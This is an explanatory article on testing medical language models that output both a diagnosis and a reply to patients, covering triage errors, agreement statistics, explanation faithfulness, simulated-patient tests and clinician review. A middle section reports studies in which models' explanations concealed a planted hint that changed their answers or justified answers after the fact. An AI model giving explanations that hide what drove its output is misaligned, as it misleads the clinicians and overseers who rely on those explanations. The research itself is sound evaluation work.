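In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) found examples of correct diagnoses paired with unsafe advice. They gave OpenAI's consumer health service 60 written cases in 16 variants each and had it choose one of four levels of urgency. In 5 of 32 responses about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, although its explanations correctly named early or mild ketoacidosis, which is always an emergency. It also gave advice that was not urgent enough in 28 of 32 responses about a severe asthma attack. In one explanation, it described raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", then argued that the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure.

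Part of this result may come from the format of the test. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that three other models chose the right letter for the asthma case at most 24 percent of the time, but gave the right advice every time in free text. Across the four emergency cases, however, half of the free-text answers fell short of emergency care, compared with 17 percent in the original format. All of those answers still recommended same-day care, and 60 percent of free-text answers made more urgent care depend on something the patient should check or report. A tester who reads only the letters could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about a model from one who reads only the free-text answers.

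Newer models may make fewer of these errors. On respiratory questions, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found advice that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 from Grok 4.1. In cancer care, *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found that a model's reasoning mentioned the correct next step but its final decision left it out in 3.1 to 9.1 percent of items, depending on the model. The model with the lowest rate simply committed more readily to an action, often the wrong one, so a low rate does not mean that the decisions are good.

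### What two scores of 90 percent leave open

Suppose the label is right for 900 of 1,000 patients and the reply is acceptable for 900. If the 100 wrong labels and the 100 unacceptable replies go to the same people, 900 patients get two good outputs. If they go to different people, only 800 do. For a label that is right in a share a of cases and a reply that is acceptable in a share b,

a + b − 1 ≤ share with both good ≤ the smaller of a and b

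The two scores also don't show how many patients get a correct label with an unacceptable reply, which could be anywhere from none to 100. To find out, testers have to score both outputs on the same conversations and count the patients with each combination of correct or incorrect label and acceptable or unacceptable reply.

Errors shared by the diagnosis and the reply affect fewer patients, but they are harder to notice because the two outputs agree. When only one output is wrong, the contradiction may alert a nurse who sees both.

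### Why the errors may coincide

Errors in a joint model's diagnosis and reply are likely to overlap because both are produced from the same vectors. Suppose a woman with a cough says her side began to hurt yesterday, but the encoder's vectors barely reflect the pain. The classification head and the decoder then both work from what looks like an ordinary cough, so the head wrongly selects bronchitis and the decoder writes a fluent reply that agrees.

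A reply that simply follows the label does not confirm it the way a second doctor would. Suppose a condition is either present or absent, and the label and an independent doctor are each right 90 percent of the time. In 100 patients, both are right about 81 times and both are wrong about once, so when they agree, they are right about 99 percent of the time. The reply agrees with the label for every patient, but the label is still right only 90 percent of the time.

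Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, showed that a single disturbance can break both a model's answers and its explanations. They trained T5, an encoder-decoder model, to answer commonsense questions and explain its answers, then added random noise to the vectors entering the encoder. The answers and explanations both held up under little noise and collapsed at about the same noise level. Noise that strong reduces the text to gibberish, though, so the experiment is weaker evidence about subtle errors such as a missed symptom.

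Asking the model for more outputs in the same response does not add independent evidence either. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), each chatbot gave a level of urgency, a rationale, a next step and a confidence rating in one response. The chatbots rated an emergency as less urgent than it was in 23 responses, all of which stated high confidence.

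The decoder can also go wrong by itself. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, trained a simple classifier on the internal vectors of Qwen 2.5 7B, an open language model, to separate dangerous cases from harmless ones. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.982, while the model's text flagged only 65 of the 144 dangerous cases, or 45 percent. The true gap is probably smaller. Nearly all the dangerous cases were physician-written vignettes and most of the harmless ones were real patient messages, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise writing style. The program that searched the model's text for urgent advice also missed some of it, and a better version raised the share of dangerous cases flagged from 45 to 73 percent. Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the text by adjusting the internal vectors. Their best method fixed 19 of the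 79 missed cases but made 4 of the 65 correct ones wrong.

Wang, Rezaii and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Need Reasoning to Classify Dementia from Speech?*, found smaller gaps in a model they trained to write a rationale and a label. A classifier on the model's internal vectors had an AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.905 for the written label. On a second dataset the scores were 0.913 and 0.862, but they varied by about six points between test splits. A classifier and a written reply that share a network are therefore likely to share some errors, but the text may not use all the information in the vectors.

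### Cohen's kappa

When a condition is rare, two outputs can agree on most patients just because both usually say "no". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected if the two outputs were unrelated but each flagged as many patients as it does now. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Suppose a model's head flags 100 of 1,000 patients as high-risk, its text flags 100, and 64 patients are in both groups.

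| | Text flags | Text does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head flags | 64 | 36 | 100 |
| Head does not flag | 36 | 864 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The outputs agree on 64 + 864 = 928 patients, or 92.8 percent. Chance alone would give an agreement of 0.1 · 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.928 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.60. That is the top of the "moderate" range on a widely used scale.

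The other 72 patients get contradictory outputs. In 36 of these cases, the head flags the patient but the text doesn't convey the alarm. That is more than a third of all the patients the head flags. If only the text reaches the patient, these are the most dangerous contradictions, but kappa gives them the same weight as the reverse error. Kappa also doesn't show how many patients are affected. If both outputs flagged half of all patients, the same kappa of 0.60 would mean 200 contradictions per 1,000.

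### Agreement in a model with two heads

Yoon and colleagues measured how well the probability from their model's head agreed with the label in its text. Kappa was 0.61 for predicting death within both 30 and 90 days, and 0.87 for checking claims against research abstracts. They also introduced AUROC-alignment, which treats the written label as the truth and tests how well the head's probabilities rank the cases. It was 0.98, 0.96 and 0.99 on the three tasks.

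AUROC-alignment ignores the threshold, so it can be high when kappa is low. If the head gave 0.4 to every patient whose text read "death" and 0.1 to everyone else, AUROC-alignment would be a perfect 1, but at a threshold of 0.5 the head would flag nobody and kappa would be 0. Yoon and colleagues therefore point to the weaknesses of threshold-dependent measures. But when they chose the threshold that maximized kappa on separate data, kappa on the mortality tasks still stayed between 0.60 and 0.62.

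A more likely explanation is that deaths are rare. Suppose the text predicts death for 20 of 1,000 patients, and the head ranks 20 other patients above all of those. AUROC-alignment is still 0.98, but even the best threshold gives a kappa of only 0.66. A clinic should therefore ask for the number of contradictions between the text and the head at the threshold it will use.

Yoon and colleagues also had another language model read each explanation without its label and infer which label it supported. The inferred label differed from the written one in less than 0.2 percent of the mortality outputs and in 4.8 percent of the claim-checking outputs. They take this as strong evidence that the explanation matches the model's classification. But the written label comes directly after the explanation in the same text, so close agreement is expected, and the check doesn't involve the head. If an explanation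 supports survival and the text ends with "alive", the output passes the check even when the head gives a 70 percent chance of death.

All these figures come from a model whose developers selected both its training explanations and its checkpoint partly for agreement. They also concern explanations, not replies to patients, which are harder to compare with a label. For example, "Are you short of breath?" fits pneumonia, a clot, asthma and heart failure. One solution is to have clinicians read the reply without seeing the label, which can sway them, and record how urgent the reply makes the problem sound, with "cannot tell" as an option. Testers can then count how often a high-risk label comes with a reply that conveys no urgency. If software rates the replies instead, the choice of program matters, since changing it moved Basu and colleagues' result by 28 points.

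### Does the label cause the text?

High agreement between the reply and the diagnosis can make the reply look like an account of how the model reached that diagnosis. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what actually determined the output. WT5 was an early model that explained its own answers, and Wiegreffe and colleagues quote its developers' warning that it might "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

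Besides the noise test, Wiegreffe and colleagues identified the words in each question that most affected the answer, hid them and retrained the model. This made the explanations worse than hiding random words did, so the answer and the explanation depended on some of the same words. They consider passing both tests necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. An answer and an explanation can depend on the same words without either influencing the other.

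A correct label can also come with a poor explanation. In *Explainable Depression Symptom Detection in Social Media*, Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2023) trained a WT5-type model to label Reddit posts for signs of depression and quote the passages that supported the label. In one post that the model correctly labelled positive, the writer described being unable to avoid thoughts about someone's death. The expert reviewers judged the passage the model quoted irrelevant to depression.

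More recent models write better explanations, but not necessarily more faithful ones. For medical exam questions, *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compared how much each piece of information affected a model's answer with how much the model's explanation implied it did. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower. The test used only 30 questions, and the interval around GPT-3.5's score ran from 0.18 to 0.77, so the ranking is uncertain. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that frontier models often justify an answer after the fact, sometimes changing the facts they cite between two versions of a question.

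*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. The researchers went through each model's reasoning one step at a time and blanked out the matching information in the question. The answer changed only about 10 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the models didn't rely on their stated reasoning, because a doctor with five good reasons for a diagnosis would also keep it after losing one.

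Their other experiment is more convincing because the researchers knew what had changed the models' answers. When they added a hint that named a wrong option as correct, the models chose that option 74 to 85 percent of the time. Most of the explanations left out the hint. Claude's mentioned it in about half of these runs, and ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did.

Questioning a model afterwards doesn't solve the problem. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models guessed which of several texts a teenager had written, then explained their reasoning after being told the answer. DeepSeek V4 referred to stereotypes in its explanations far more often than the others did, yet it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence when it judged the texts without knowing the answer.

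### Changing the label and observing the reply

Changing only the label is a direct way to test whether it influences the text. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, did this with language models that judge summaries. The judge compared a summary by a language model with one by an older program. The summaries stayed the same across runs, but the labels were absent, correct, swapped or meaningless. Both the verdicts and the explanations shifted towards the labels. The researchers also measured how much the explanation changed when the verdict did not, which a test of verdicts alone would miss.

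For those judges, any influence of the label is a fault. In a joint model that writes its label first, the designers want the label to influence the reply, and a tester can measure how much it does. For the woman with the cough and the sore side, the tester would force the label token to "pulmonary embolism", generate 20 replies, then force it to "bronchitis" and generate 20 more from the same conversation. Clinicians who don't know which label produced which reply would mark the ones that send her for care today. The effect of the label is

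E = p(urgent reply | x, c = embolism) − p(urgent reply | x, c = bronchitis)

where x is the conversation and c the forced label. If 18 of 20 replies are urgent with the first label and 5 of 20 with the second, E is 0.65. If 12 of 20 are urgent with both, E is 0, and any agreement between label and reply probably comes from the conversation they share. The tester would repeat this over many conversations, using labels the model itself considers plausible, because a far-fetched label creates an input unlike anything in its training.

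When E, the label's effect on the reply, is large, a doctor who corrects the label also corrects the reply, but a wrong label can turn a safe reply into a dangerous one. When E is near zero, a wrong label does less damage, but correcting it barely changes the reply the patient receives. Testers should therefore count separately how often a corrected label makes an unsafe reply safe and how often a wrong label makes a safe one unsafe. In an emergency, the reply should stay urgent even when the label is wrong.

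With a classification head on the encoder, E is always zero because the decoder never receives the label. The tester has to edit the conversation instead, for example by removing the mention of pain on breathing in, and check whether both the class probabilities and the reply change. If only the probabilities change, the reply does not depend on a symptom that affects the diagnosis.

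## How the model's own questions change the evidence for its diagnosis

In a recorded consultation, the patient's answers stay the same whatever the model would have asked. In use, a joint model writes half of the conversation. Its reply asks a question, the patient answers, and the next diagnosis rests on that answer. If x_t is the conversation at turn t, y_t the model's reply and a_t the patient's answer, then

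x_{t+1} = x_t + y_t + a_t

where the plus signs mean that each message is added to the end. The next diagnosis is p(c | x_{t+1}), so a poor question leaves a gap in the evidence for every later diagnosis.

### How an early guess can confirm itself

Suppose the woman with the cough and the sore side has a blood clot in her lung. Her calf is also swollen, but she hasn't mentioned it because she thinks she strained it. To simplify the arithmetic, assume only two explanations are possible: a chest infection at 92 percent and a clot at 8 percent. The rates below are invented.

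| Question | "Yes" with an infection | "Yes" with a clot | Probability of a clot after "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is either of your legs swollen? | 2% | 40% | 63% |
| Are you coughing up phlegm? | 60% | 30% | 4% |
| Has anyone at home had a cold? | 50% | 25% | 4% |

A model that follows its leading guess asks about phlegm and colds. The woman truthfully says yes to both, and the probability of a clot falls to 2 percent. Both updates are correct, yet the model is now more certain of the wrong diagnosis. A doctor who read the transcript would probably agree with the model, because nothing in the text points to a clot.

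*MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of two examiners who hear the same complaint, a three-week headache. One asks about scalp tenderness, jaw pain and vision, and finds giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness. The other suspects migraine or tension, asks about stress, screen time, hydration and family history, and diagnoses a tension headache. The paper's dataset links each symptom to a standard medical code, so a program can detect that none of the second examiner's questions concerned arteritis.

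Premature closure is settling on a diagnosis before gathering enough information. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from multiple-choice medical questions and found that five frontier models still picked an answer 53 to 82 percent of the time. Safety-focused prompts lowered the rate but did not eliminate the problem. The exam format encourages picking an answer, though, so these rates probably overstate how often the models would commit to a diagnosis too early in a conversation.

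Asking more questions is only a partial remedy. In *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), models that asked more questions in non-emergency cases tended to score higher for history-taking, but some asked several and still scored poorly. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) describes four failed consultations in detail. In one, the model chose an attractive diagnosis after considering only the evidence for it. The other three ended without a diagnosis, after the model asked unfocused questions or failed to act on findings already in the record.

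### Clinicians lead the training conversations

Most training conversations come from consultations that a clinician led. Their text depends on which questions the clinician chose and how the patient answered them. When the model leads instead, patients may answer any given question as before, but the model chooses different questions. The classifier then receives conversations of a kind that was rare in its training data.

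When the model chooses the questions, a missing symptom can mean something different. If a doctor's consultation about chest pain contains no mention of swollen legs, the doctor may have had good reason to think a clot unlikely. If the model led the consultation, it may never have asked. A classifier trained on doctors' conversations can treat the two transcripts alike and underestimate the risk in the second. A high score on recorded consultations doesn't rule this out, because a doctor chose the questions in all of them.

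### What an interviewer's questions give away

A clinician's questions also reveal what the clinician suspects. The DAIC-WOZ interviews about psychological distress show how far a classifier can use this. An animated character called Ellie interviews each participant, and a hidden person chooses what she says from a stock of 191 phrases. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained two kinds of network to detect depression from only one side of the conversation and scored them by F1, averaged over the groups with and without depression.

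| Network | Participant's words only | Ellie's words only |
|---|---|---|
| Longformer, an encoder for long texts | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Graph network linking words and interviews | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The evaluation set had only 35 interviews, 12 of them with depressed people. The published scores are consistent with the graph network misclassifying five people from their own words and four from Ellie's, a difference of only one interview. Surprisingly, the network did about as well with Ellie's stock phrases as with the participants' own words.

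Most of the useful phrases came late in the interview. A Longformer trained on the second half of Ellie's side scored 0.84, the same as one trained on her side of the whole interview, while one trained on the first half scored 0.60. In the second half, Ellie asks about past mental health problems. She may ask anyone whether they have been diagnosed with depression, but if they say yes, she asks follow-up questions such as "do you still go to therapy now". The network can therefore learn to recognise the follow-up questions and ignore everything else. Past treatment is evidence of depression, but a screening tool that relies on it will tend to miss people who haven't been diagnosed.

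The shortcut may be less reliable on new interviews. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on DAIC-WOZ and two other collections, this time also using held-out test sets. On the DAIC-WOZ test set, the Longformer scored lower with Ellie's words (0.53) than with the participants' (0.68), while the graph network scored slightly higher with Ellie's (0.62 against 0.59). On E-DAIC, where the interviewer is fully automatic, the Longformer scored 0.56 with the interviewer's words and 0.40 with the participants'. An automated interviewer's words can therefore also reveal the diagnosis, though 0.56 is a poor score.

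### Training a classifier to ignore the type of question

Zhang and Poellabauer (2025), in *Mitigating Interviewer Bias in Multimodal Depression Detection*, tried to remove the shortcut during training. A language model first sorted the interviewer's questions into seven types, such as open-ended or specific probing. They then added a second classifier, called an adversary, which tries to guess the type of question from the network's internal vectors. The total loss is

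L = L_main − λ · L_adv

where L_main is the loss for detecting depression and L_adv the adversary's loss. The adversary learns to lower its own loss as usual. On the way back into the shared network, however, the training program reverses the sign of the adversary's gradient, which pushes the vectors towards containing less information about the type of question.

With the reversal, F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.82 on DAIC-WOZ but rose from 0.71 to 0.72 and from 0.70 to 0.73 on two collections with less structured interviews. Zhang and Poellabauer take the fall as a sign that the network had relied on the shortcut. That is plausible, but a variant with the reversal and no question labels did just as well as the full method on all three collections, so the gains may come from a general effect on training rather than from removing information about questions. The two researchers tested transfer between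 collections only with the full method, so it is unclear whether the reversal helps there.

The two studies report very different results on ANDROIDS, a collection of 116 Italian interviews. Watawana and colleagues report an F1 of 0.97 for a graph network that used only the interviewer's words, while Zhang and Poellabauer report 0.59 for a similar network. Both teams used automatic transcripts. Watawana and colleagues took the interviewer's speech from the gaps between the participant's turns, and stray fragments in those gaps may have helped their network. Until someone explains the difference, the score of 0.97 is weak evidence that the interviewer's questions alone reveal the diagnosis.

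### When the model is the interviewer

A joint model that learned this shortcut can mistake its own questions for evidence. Suppose that, in the training interviews, the question about therapy came up with 60 percent of depressed people and 10 percent of the others. A classifier that starts at a 20 percent probability of depression would then raise it to 60 percent on reading the question:

(0.2 · 0.6) / (0.2 · 0.6 + 0.8 · 0.1) = 0.6

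If the model asks everyone about therapy, the question is not evidence of depression, but the classifier still raises the probability of depression by 40 points. The higher probability can lead the model to ask more questions about depression, which the classifier counts as further evidence.

Testers can check for this by inserting the same question into many conversations, with an uninformative answer such as "I'd rather not say", and measuring how far the probability moves, which should be very little. Removing the model's questions from the classifier's input would prevent the error, but answers like "yes, twice" mean little without them. A joint model also needs the questions to write its next reply, so excluding them from the diagnosis would require a second pass through the network. Developers could instead train the classifier on conversations that the model led, with patients whom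 clinicians have diagnosed independently.

### The same questions from a person and from an avatar

People may also speak differently to a machine, even when the questions are identical. In *Qualitative Analysis of Responses in Estimating Older Adults Cognitive Functioning*, Igarashi, Iijima and colleagues (2024) had 34 older people in Tokyo answer the same everyday questions from a human interviewer and from an on-screen avatar that resembled him, at least a month apart. Half attended a day centre for people with dementia, and half came from an employment centre for retired people.

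With the avatar, people with high cognitive function used far fewer fillers, such as "um", than those with low function (7.0 against 11.3, relative to the amount they said). With the human interviewer, the two groups hardly differed (11.7 against 11.0). Fillers would therefore be of little use to a classifier trained on the human-led conversations, though they are informative in the avatar-led ones. A cutoff of 9 would separate the two averages in avatar-led conversations but would flag the typical person with high function in human-led ones.

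A BERT classifier assigned 33 of the 34 people to the correct group (97.1 percent) from avatar-led conversations and 30 (88.2 percent) from human-led ones. A difference of three people doesn't show that avatars are better interviewers, especially since the groups were so far apart in cognitive function that the task was easy. Participants could speak to the avatar only while someone held down a button, which may have reduced the fillers. Igarashi and colleagues trained and tested each classifier on the same kind of conversation, so the study doesn't measure how much accuracy falls when the interviewer changes.

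Designers can also choose replies to improve the evidence for a diagnosis. *Alzheimer's Dementia Detection through Spontaneous Dialogue with Proactive Robotic Listeners* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2022) proposes a robot that asks follow-up questions when a person falls silent, so that a dementia classifier gets more speech to analyze. The paper describes the design but does not test it.

### When to commit to a diagnosis

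A model that updates its diagnosis at every turn also needs a rule for when to act on it, since it may be wrong if it commits early, but help may come too late if it waits. In *EMSDialog*, a collection of synthetic emergency calls, Ge, Murtaza and colleagues (2026) found that untrained language models made confident guesses on little evidence and then kept changing them.

In *DoC*, Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026) trained a small model to choose between a diagnosis and "defer" after every second utterance. The training conversations were labelled with a final diagnosis but not with the moment it became clear, so the researchers estimated that moment. They took a model trained on complete conversations and had it diagnose each partial conversation eight times. They then chose the earliest point, after the opening exchanges, from which at least three quarters of the diagnoses were correct at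 every step to the end of the conversation. They first trained the small model to defer before that point and diagnose after it.

Reinforcement learning then rewarded early, correct and stable decisions. A correct first diagnosis earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4.5, and never committing loses 1.5. Counting only these points, making a diagnosis is better than never committing once its chance of being right exceeds about 55 percent. However, every wrong diagnosis loses the same number of points, so mistaking a heart attack for indigestion is penalized no more than the reverse. A clinic would want different penalties and thresholds.

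Three measures describe the result. Suppose the patient has a clot and the conversation has ten decision points. The model defers twice, answers "pneumonia" once and then answers "clot" seven times. Its first commitment, "pneumonia", is wrong. Earliness is 1 minus the position of the first correct answer divided by the number of decision points, so here it is 1 − 4/10, or 60 percent. Post-commit error is the share of wrong answers from the first commitment onward, which is one in eight, or 12.5 percent.

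| Test set and model | First commitment correct | Earliness | Post-commit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency simulations, DoC | 76.7% | 66.1% | 16.4% |
| Emergency simulations, Claude Opus 5 | 82.8% | 71.5% | 17.9% |
| Emergency simulations, GPT-6 Sol | 75.0% | 75.5% | 18.1% |
| History-taking exams, DoC | 51.2% | 38.1% | 48.3% |
| History-taking exams, Claude Opus 5 | 53.6% | 36.3% | 52.7% |
| History-taking exams, GPT-6 Sol | 48.8% | 38.2% | 53.9% |

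DoC matched much larger models with only 1.7 billion parameters, but the larger models had no training on the task and ran with reasoning mode off. The test sets contain 60 and 69 conversations. With 46 of 60 first commitments correct, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 65 to 86 percent, which is too wide to rank the three models. On the history-taking exams, about half of the first commitments were wrong, and six of the test conversations had diagnoses that never appeared in training.

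One clinician with emergency training reviewed DoC's decisions on the 60 simulations and rated 35 helpful, 5 neutral and 20 harmful. Of the 25 that were not helpful, 11 involved a wrong diagnosis. The other 14 involved poor timing, a failure to commit or a later reversed decision. A test that measures only final accuracy could miss these problems. The clinician could see the correct answers while rating, which may have made the ratings harsher or more lenient than they would be during a call.

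DoC listens to clinicians without asking questions, so these results don't show how a model's own questions affect the evidence. But even a silent assistant can influence the evidence once a clinician reads its output. For example, a paramedic who sees "stroke" on the screen a fifth of the way through the conversation may stop asking about blood sugar.

### Closed-loop tests with simulated patients

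In a closed-loop test, the model holds the whole conversation with a simulated patient, played by another language model. Testers give the patient an opening complaint and a medical history that the model can't see. The model asks questions, the patient answers, and testers record the model's diagnosis and reply at every turn. They can then see which question the model failed to ask, as well as the final error.

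*DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test for psychiatric interviews, with 345 simulated patients and 23 disorders. At each turn, the model under test lists the disorders it considers possible and asks a question, much as a joint model would. The simulator first identifies which item in the patient's history the question concerns. A separate step receives only that item and writes the answer, so the patient cannot accidentally reveal anything else. The interview ends when the model gives a diagnosis or after 20 turns.

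| Model | Correct diagnoses | Average turns | Required evidence collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76% | 8.4 | 69% |
| GPT 5.4 | 74% | 15.1 | 73% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71% | 7.3 | 67% |
| Qwen3 235B | 46% | 11.5 | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41% | 19.4 | 63% |

The top three models reached similar accuracy, but GPT 5.4 took about twice as many turns as Gemini. Llama used almost every turn available and still did worst, because few of its questions helped to separate the disorders it was considering. All five models gave diagnoses while missing, on average, a quarter or more of the required evidence, so some of the correct diagnoses may have been lucky.

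The results also depend on the simulator. When Shin and colleagues replaced the model that played the patient and judged the interviews, the average length of GPT 5.4's interviews fell from 15.1 turns to 10.6, and its accuracy fell from 74 to 70 percent. If the simulator can't match a question to the patient's history, the simulated patient says they are unsure or don't have the symptom, so an oddly worded question could produce a false "no". The strict rules also prevent the simulated patient from volunteering symptoms that nobody asked about, as real patients do.

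*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) lists other known faults of simulated patients, including invented details, inconsistent characters and unrealistic behaviour. Simulated patients can also be too articulate. When *VeriSim* (2026) made its simulated patients communicate less clearly, the accuracy of the medical models it tested fell by about 16 to 22 percentage points. BioMistral-7B's accuracy, for example, fell from 64.2 to 41.8 percent.

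Testers can isolate the effect of the model's questions by having a clinician and the model each interview the same simulated patients, then running the model's classifier on both sets of transcripts. If the classifier is right for 88 percent of patients after the clinician's interviews and 76 percent after the model's, the model's questions lowered accuracy by 12 points, including any loss that occurred because its transcripts differ from the training data. A test on recorded consultations would have produced only the higher figure.

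### Tests with people

A randomised study at the University of Oxford found the largest gap between a model alone and a model in conversation. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read descriptions of everyday medical problems, written as if the participant were the patient, and had to choose the right level of care and name possible conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search.

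When given the full descriptions directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 percent. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2 percent. They did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

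GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7 percent of cases when it had the whole description, but in only 65.7 percent of its conversations with people. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that 16 began with an incomplete account of the problem. The person added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16, either unprompted or because the model asked. Many participants then failed to pick out the relevant condition from the model's suggestions. A clinic that reads a joint model's diagnosis directly would avoid this last problem, but the diagnosis would still be less reliable when the patient left out information that the model didn't ask about.

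The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were healthy people reading about someone else's symptoms. A person in pain might describe the problem more fully, or be too frightened to describe it well.

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the users. The simulated users did better than the real ones, naming a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, and they varied much less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right level of care or none did. Their scores only weakly predicted how well real people chose the level of care, and were unrelated to how well they named the conditions. The simulated patients in *DIPSY* follow stricter rules. Shin and colleagues had psychologists rate how realistic they were, but those ratings don't establish whether a model that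 succeeds with them will succeed with real patients.

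## Clinician review of generated replies

Many services that let a model write to patients also have a clinician check what it writes. The harm a clinician can prevent depends largely on when they see the text. Suppose the woman with the cough and the sore side has a blood clot, and the model's reply tells her to rest at home. A doctor who reads the reply before it is sent can replace it. A doctor who watches the conversation live can correct it within seconds, but one who reads the transcript the next morning may be too late.

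| Arrangement | What the clinician sees | When harm can still be prevented | Clinician time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each reply | The conversation and a draft | Before the patient reads the reply | Some for every message |
| Live supervision | The conversation as it happens | After a message appears, before the patient acts on it | The whole conversation |
| Later review | The transcript and proposed diagnoses | Before treatment, but after the patient has read the replies | A few minutes per patient |
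| Review of flagged cases | Only the conversations that software selects | Depends on how soon someone responds to the flag | Little, if flags are rare |

### Approval before a reply goes out

Clinicians review generated replies mainly in patient portals, the websites where patients write to their clinic. The software passes an incoming message to a language model, which drafts an answer. The clinician then opens the message and the draft, checks the patient's record if necessary, and sends the draft, edits it or writes a new reply. The patient sees only replies that a clinician has approved, so in principle the review can stop every harmful reply.

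Having clinicians review generated replies doesn't reliably save time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. The drafts were longer than clinicians' own replies, and measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

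Approving every message is even harder in a live conversation. If a model asks 20 questions and a doctor takes five minutes to approve each one, the patient waits an hour and forty minutes. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a looser arrangement at the telehealth platform Alan. A general practitioner has to rate every reply from Alan's chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes, and can edit replies or take over the conversation. If the patient reads a reply before the doctor reviews it, the doctor can only correct it afterwards.

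### Withholding the advice but not the questions

Vedadi and colleagues propose a system that can question patients freely but withholds any diagnosis or individual advice until a physician approves it. The system, guardrailed AMIE, is a version of Google's research system for medical conversation. One agent takes the history and asks further questions to narrow down the possible diagnoses. Another checks each message for individual advice and, if necessary, rewrites it before the patient sees it. When one patient asked about cancer, the system replied that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities yet. After the conversation, a third agent writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps.

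The physician sees the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. They can edit the note and the message, then send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

The researchers tested physician review of the system's messages with 60 invented cases played by actors. Physicians accepted the message, with or without edits, in 56 cases (93.3 percent). Review took about 40 percent less physician time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study.

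A high acceptance rate measures the physicians' satisfaction rather than their accuracy. Independent physicians judged that the message had not been edited appropriately in 43.3 percent of cases. The reviewers' edits improved the diagnosis in only 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. Vedadi and colleagues offer several explanations, including the reviewers' lack of training for the task and regression towards the mean (diagnoses that start out unusually good are more likely to get worse than better). The reviewers did consistently correct details that the system had made up.

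Missing information is harder to correct. The system asked about 64.2 percent of the warning signs that the examiners had listed for each case, a higher share than either of two groups of clinicians working under the same rules. Good doctors don't ask about every sign on such a list, but the reviewer still has to notice any important question that the model didn't ask.

Withholding advice is also risky, because a patient who needs an ambulance can't wait for a physician to work through a queue. A system that withholds advice therefore needs an exception for emergencies. In interviews, the reviewing physicians said they wanted more flexible ways to escalate care and to contact the patient directly.

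### Live supervision in a Boston clinic

In live supervision, the clinician watches the conversation as it happens and can stop it. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) used this arrangement in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, which tested AMIE with real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. This version of AMIE keeps a running list of possible diagnoses and uses it to choose its next question. It has no classification head, but it closely resembles a joint model because the same underlying language model produces the diagnoses and the replies.

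Patients with an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. A physician joined each patient on a video call, explained the setup, then turned off their camera and microphone and followed the chat on the patient's shared screen. Physicians had instructions to stop the chat if the patient asked them to, or if they saw an immediate risk of harm to the patient or others, severe distress caused by the chat, or potential for clinical harm. Afterwards, the physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors.

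One hundred patients completed the chat, and 98 of them also attended their appointment. The supervisors didn't stop any chats, but they made remarks to three patients. One remark clarified symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and the third corrected AMIE's description of a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the later version of the study in *The Lancet*, reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

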